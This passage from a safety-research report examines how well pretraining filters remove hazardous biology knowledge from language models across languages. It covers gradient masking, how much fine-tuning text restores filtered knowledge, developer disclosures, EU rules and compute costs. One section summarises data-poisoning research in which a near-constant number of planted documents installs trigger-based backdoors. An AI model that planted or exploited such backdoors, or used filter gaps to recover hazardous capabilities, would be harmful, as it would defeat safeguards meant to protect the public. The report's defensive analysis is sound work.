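Masking limited what the model learned from missed text much better than ordinary filtering. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million missed tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The researchers call this ratio leakage, and it was about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for ordinary filtering. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

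The labelled and missed documents were both in Spanish and easy to tell apart from the English stories, so these figures don't measure how much hazardous knowledge would leak through Spanish text. If a model treated a missed German beekeeping page mainly as German text rather than as text about beekeeping, leakage could be close to 100%, and masking would be no better than filtering.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. Masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general ability. Masking needed about 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach that level. This is better evidence about technical knowledge, but it again comes from only one language.

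### Restoring filtered knowledge by fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on more text, adding to what the filter missed. Fine-tuning experiments therefore also measure how much text restores a capability, and their results vary enormously.

| Work | Model size | Test of recovery | Target text needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
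| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology questions | Not undone after 305 million tokens |

The tests probably explain much of the difference. The models in *DETER* learned from web pages, and recovery meant predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model can get better at that partly by learning how papers are written, and 0.1 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel, can't contain much medicine. Shilov and colleagues compared their filtered models with one trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, so catching up took over half as much text as the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that require particular facts, which a model can't get from learning writing style.

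The questions are the more relevant test for misuse. The lowest figure in the table mainly shows how easily a filtered model picks up the language of a field.

*DETER* adds suppression to filtering to make the filtered capability harder to restore by fine-tuning. A classifier first removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developers take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In the largest model, undoing both filtering and suppression took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone.

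Documents that the classifier misses weaken both parts of this defence, because the suppression steps leave them out too. Suppression can counter what the model learns from a missed German page only if the effect of suppressing English pages spreads to German. The effect did spread from web pages to medical papers and exam questions, but the unlearning experiments suggest that spread between languages is unreliable. The tests of this method did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown how much missed documents weaken the defence, even in English.

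Text that a filter misses can also help an attacker without affecting test results. Marosi and Antal compared chess models trained on 3% of the examples of replies to check with models trained on none. After the remaining examples were added back to the training data, the first group needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill. A model trained on some hazardous German text might fail an English test and still be easier to fine-tune for the hazardous capability.

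### Is data poisoning a fair comparison?

The argument that larger models need more accurate filters draws on research into data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. An attacker needed almost the same number of planted documents at every model size, so the planted share of the corpus fell by a factor of about 40.

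The attacks installed backdoors, which make a model behave in a chosen way when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The model learns the same link between trigger and behaviour from every planted document, but it may learn a few different facts, out of thousands, from each stray beekeeping page.

In the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, recall of a single fact rose fastest over about the first 300 mentions. As a rough estimate, if beekeeping consisted of 2,000 facts, each needing 300 mentions, and a typical page mentioned 20 of them, a model would need 30,000 pages to learn them. It could need fewer if it could work out some facts from others.

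Sometimes a filter misses too little text to teach a model much. *Dango* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers filtered English out of its training data, removing 30% of the documents and then English-heavy lines from the rest. Short English phrases and names remained. From these, the model could learn weak associations between words, but it could not write long, coherent English sentences.

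Rathi and Radford's results are evidence against the idea that the number of pages needed is constant but much larger than for a backdoor, at least at the model sizes they tested. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the amount of medical text that their filter missed must have grown roughly thirtyfold between the smallest and the largest model. If a fixed amount were enough, the largest filtered model should have been closest to its unfiltered counterpart, but it was furthest behind.

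However, a very large filtered model could reach a dangerous level of ability while remaining far behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, though they improved less with size than unfiltered models did. Poisoning research is a poor guide to how many missed documents would make a filtered model dangerous, but it is a reason not to be reassured by a falling share of hazardous text alone.

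### Putting the factors together

The amount of hazardous text, the filter's recall and the transfer between languages combine into one estimate. For questions in English:

effective missed text = sum over all languages of (hazardous tokens × (1 − recall) × transfer rate)

Recall here means the recall of the whole filter, including any blocklist stage. The transfer rate is the value of a token in that language relative to an English token, so it is 1 for English.

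In this invented example, a corpus has 100 million tokens about beekeeping in English and 20 million in other languages. A filter with a recall of 0.98 in English and 0.5 in the other languages misses 2 million English tokens and 10 million others. At a transfer rate of 0.2, those 10 million count as another 2 million English tokens, which doubles the effective total to 4 million. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

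| Change | From English (million tokens) | From other languages (million tokens) | Total (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only 4 million tokens in other languages | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 million tokens in other languages | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Recall of 0.95 in other languages | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Recall of 0 in other languages | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Transfer rate of 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
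| Transfer rate of 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| English recall of 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them for other languages has the same effect. The transfer rate adds the most uncertainty to how much the other languages contribute, since published measurements range from under 1% to about two thirds, though they don't all measure the same thing. Developers have more control over recall. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 outside English removes nine tenths of the language gap, whatever the transfer rate is.

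English still matters most in this example. In the last row, losing eight points of English recall adds more effective text than any of the changes to the other languages. A developer who lowered English accuracy to cover more languages could easily end up worse off on English questions.

The filter leaves a larger share of the effective text when someone asks in a language other than English. If we treat the other languages as one and assume that transfer works equally well in both directions, the 10 million missed tokens in those languages count in full and the 2 million missed English tokens count for 0.4 million, for a total of 10.4 million. Without a filter, the total would be 40 million, so 26% of the effective text remains. For English questions, 4 million out of 104 million remains, or about 4%.

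If beekeeping followed the chess relation in a strong model (*τ* = 0.015), a question that an unfiltered model would answer correctly 90% of the time would have these chances of a correct answer:

- 23% in English if the filter missed nothing in other languages
- 32% in English with the language gap
- 71% in the other language with the language gap

If these assumptions hold, the language gap makes the filter modestly less effective in English and leaves most of the capability available to anyone who asks in the other language.

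The estimate's weakest point is that it counts all tokens equally. Ten copies of one German page count ten times as much as a single copy, though the extra copies add no new facts. But a page with the one step that no English source describes counts no more than any other. The estimate also assumes that the transfer rate for a subject is the same as for single facts. With gradient masking, it would also have to account for leakage. At the 0.7% leakage measured for Spanish stories, the 2 million effective tokens from other languages would shrink to about 13,000, but only if missed German text ended up in the same part of the model as labelled English text.

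## What developers disclose, and what wider coverage would cost

Outsiders usually have no access to a developer's hazard filter or training data, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes to judge how well the filter works in each language.

### What developers say about their filters

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered the pretraining data for these open-weight models to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which describes OpenAI's tests of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, adds that the developers roughly halved several biology-related datasets. These descriptions don't give the filters' recall, the amount of text they removed or the languages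 they covered.

The missing languages matter because gpt-oss works well in many of them. The larger model averaged 81.3% on the MMLU exam professionally translated into 14 languages, compared with 90.0% on the English original.

OpenAI wrote in more general terms about GPT-5, a closed model from the same month. The training data passage in the *GPT-5* system card mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content. It gives sexual material involving minors as its example and doesn't mention weapons.

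Google trained its open-weight Gemma 4 models on text in over 140 languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists filters for child sexual abuse material and for personal and other sensitive data, and filtering for quality and safety under the company's policies. Those policies cover instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so the safety filtering may remove weapons knowledge, but Google does not say whether it does.

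Anthropic has published more about how to build a weapons filter, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but this doesn't show which filter, if any, the company used for a released Claude model.

A developer that says nothing about a weapons filter may still have one. This applies to Meta, Mistral and the main Chinese developers of open-weight models as much as to Google. Developers may keep quiet to protect trade secrets, or to avoid revealing which languages their filters handle worst. Any list of developers known to filter for weapons knowledge may therefore be incomplete.

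There is better evidence that two recent models had no such filter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the training text of an open-weight model. Reflection says its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's training data was not filtered this way. Yet Reflection already adapts its quality filters to different languages. Multilingual web pages made up 5% of Beam's pretraining data, or about 1.2 trillion tokens, which is more than twice the training data of a *Deep Ignorance* model.

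The second model is *Apertus*, whose developers used text in 1,811 languages and toxicity filters in nine. The labels behind most of those filters cover violence, abuse, and bias based on race, gender, religion or ability, so the filters were not designed to catch technical papers. The developers describe no weapons filter, and they applied no quality or toxicity filter outside the 20 largest languages. Outsiders can see these gaps because the developers documented their data in detail and released their code. They could not tell whether a closed developer had the same gaps.

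### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers who don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

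The template has fields for the languages in the data and for measures to remove illegal content, but none for how well those measures work in each language. The European Commission chose not to require details of how developers curate their data, because these may be trade secrets. According to its *General FAQ*, developers can add further information voluntarily. The field on illegal content is also poorly suited to weapons knowledge, because much of that knowledge comes from scientific papers that are legal to publish.

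Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4, shows how little such summaries can reveal about languages and filtering. On languages, Google says only that it trains its models to work with a wide range, including the EU's official languages. On illegal content, it says its filtering may remove pornographic or violent material and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. AIAL, an Irish research lab that grades these summaries, gave this one a C for both transparency and usefulness in its *Gemma 4* assessment, mainly because Google answered in general terms where the template for the summaries requires detail. AIAL also found it almost identical to the summary for the Gemini 3 Pro models.

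A voluntary code of practice goes further for the most advanced models. An opening principle of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is that developers should reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The chapter's requirements for a developer's safety framework do not mention languages. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, notes that the code gives filtering training data as an example of a suitable safeguard. Developers who sign the code must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before release. That report could be a suitable place to give a filter's recall for each language, because developers could submit the figures without telling the public where the filter is weakest.

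But the chapter may not apply to the models with the widest range of languages. The law presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold.

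### How much computing a multilingual filter needs

Classifying all of FineWeb2 with a multilingual model the size of base mmBERT, which has 307 million parameters, would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The corpus has 5 billion non-English documents totaling 20 terabytes, or about 5 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. The model would use about two operations per parameter to read each token.

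The time this takes depends on how efficiently the chips run. O'Brien and colleagues ran their English filter in about 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. They estimate that the filter used 0.83% of training compute, which works out to about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per chip-hour. At that speed, the multilingual classifier would need about 47,000 chip-hours. Spiesberger and colleagues used the same type of chip far more efficiently to compute embeddings, and scaling their run to a model of this size gives about 1,200 chip-hours.

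Translation takes much longer. At the speed reported in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers*, translating all 5 billion documents into English would take about 750,000 chip-hours. The table compares these figures with the 2.1 million H100 chip-hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | H100 chip-hours | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training time |
|---|---|---|
| Small multilingual classifier on every document | 1,200–47,000 | 0.1–2% |
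| Larger classifier (3.6 billion active parameters) on every document | 14,000–550,000 | 1–26% |
| Translation of every document | 750,000 | 36% |
| Small classifier on every document, then translation of the top 1% | 9,000–55,000 | 0.4–3% |

Running a small classifier over all 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Beam's corpus would take about 0.25% of the compute that Reflection used for pretraining. This is a rough figure, but a developer with enough compute to train a large model clearly has enough to run a small classifier on text in every language. Filtering also takes a smaller share of compute as models grow, because the compute for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, while the compute for training also depends on the size of the model.

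The larger classifier in the table is the same size as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which OpenAI designed to classify text according to a written policy. That model might judge difficult documents better than a smaller classifier would, but nobody seems to have shown that it does so in many languages. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a multilingual test in a chat setting, but the company notes that this test does not directly assess classification.

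Translating only the documents that the small classifier scores as most hazardous looks like the best use of extra compute. An English classifier or an English-speaking specialist can then check them, which should reduce false alarms. This does little for recall, because hazardous pages that the small classifier scored low are never translated. Like Joshi's group, the developers of the Arabic safety filter *FanarGuard* (2025) used Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text.

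None of these figures includes the cost of labels, and a specialist who reads Amharic may be harder to find than more chips.

### Lower thresholds or less technical text

Lowering the threshold in languages where recall is uncertain takes almost no computing. In the earlier examples, it removed no more harmless text in German than in English, but it removed almost a third of the harmless text in Hindi. A developer can check which case applies to a language by planting translated pages on a harmless subject.

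Without that check, lowering thresholds wherever recall is uncertain would tend to remove the most text from the languages that have the least, because those are usually the languages where classifiers work worst and labelled examples are scarcest.

A more drastic option is to leave out all technical text in languages that the developer can't check. Deciding whether a page is about science is easier than deciding whether it is hazardous, and Reflection already uses small classifiers to sort web pages this way. Pages on science and engineering contained about 6% of its web tokens before cleaning, though that figure leaves out most non-English text. But Reflection valued such material so highly that, together with scientific PDFs, it made up 24% of Beam's pretraining data. Removing it from a language would therefore be a far greater loss than the 6% figure suggests.

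This option makes the most sense for a language with a lot of technical text, where the filter is likely to miss many hazardous pages. But a language with that much text probably has enough speakers and tools for the developer to build a proper filter. In the smallest languages, where most pages come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, it would remove very little hazardous text and would also delete the few pages on medicine or farming.

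Gradient masking might let a developer keep more non-English text while limiting what the model learns from hazardous pages that the filter missed, but no one has tested it on pages missed because of their language.

### Effects on speakers of smaller languages

Models already perform worse in languages with little text. On the translated MMLU exam, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.0% in German, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. A filter that removed a lot of harmless Yoruba text could widen that gap.

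Weak transfer between languages makes such losses worse, because a model may not be able to replace missing Yoruba health information with what it learned in English. It also limits how much the hazardous Arabic text that filters miss helps a model answer questions in English.

The harmless text that hazard filters are most likely to remove is also some of the most useful. In English, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist wrongly flagged many news stories about COVID-19. Hazard filters could also wrongly flag farming text, because pages on diseases of bees, cattle or crops share vocabulary with the biology papers that the filters remove. OpenAI suggests that open-weight models could be especially valuable in global health, where cost and privacy matter. No study seems to have measured how much medical, public-health or farming text a hazard filter removes in each language.

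The total share of text removed would not show this loss. Suppose a corpus has 1 million pages in a language, 20,000 of them about health. A filter removes 10,000 pages, including 9,000 harmless pages about health. It has removed 1% of the pages in that language but 45% of the health pages.

### How much a small removal costs

The best reply to these worries is that a well-aimed filter removes little data and does the model little harm. O'Brien's and Chen's groups found little or no loss of general ability in their experiments. Despite OpenAI's filtering, the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, one of the company's strongest models at the time, on a test of health conversations. However, there is no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, and o3 may also have been trained on filtered data.

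Developers also accept much larger losses for other reasons. Reflection's quality filters removed about 86% of the English web text left after deduplication. The *Apertus* developers lost about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones by respecting websites' opt-outs from AI crawling.

The main experiments tested models on English data or did not report results by language, and English has plenty of spare text. When O'Brien and colleagues removed documents from the final phase of training for their weak filter, they replaced them with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. In a language with few scientific pages, a developer might not have any replacements.

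The *Apertus* developers left out quality and toxicity filters in smaller languages for a similar reason: available text falls off so quickly. Their decision suggests that even an ordinary filter can seem to remove too much text in a small language, though they did not report testing how much it would have removed.

The harm from wider coverage depends mainly on the filter's precision in each language. A filter that removes 0.2% of the Swahili text, half of it truly hazardous, would probably do Swahili speakers little harm, but one that removes 5%, most of it about disease, could do a lot. A developer could check by training two small multilingual models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing their answers to ordinary health and farming questions in each language.
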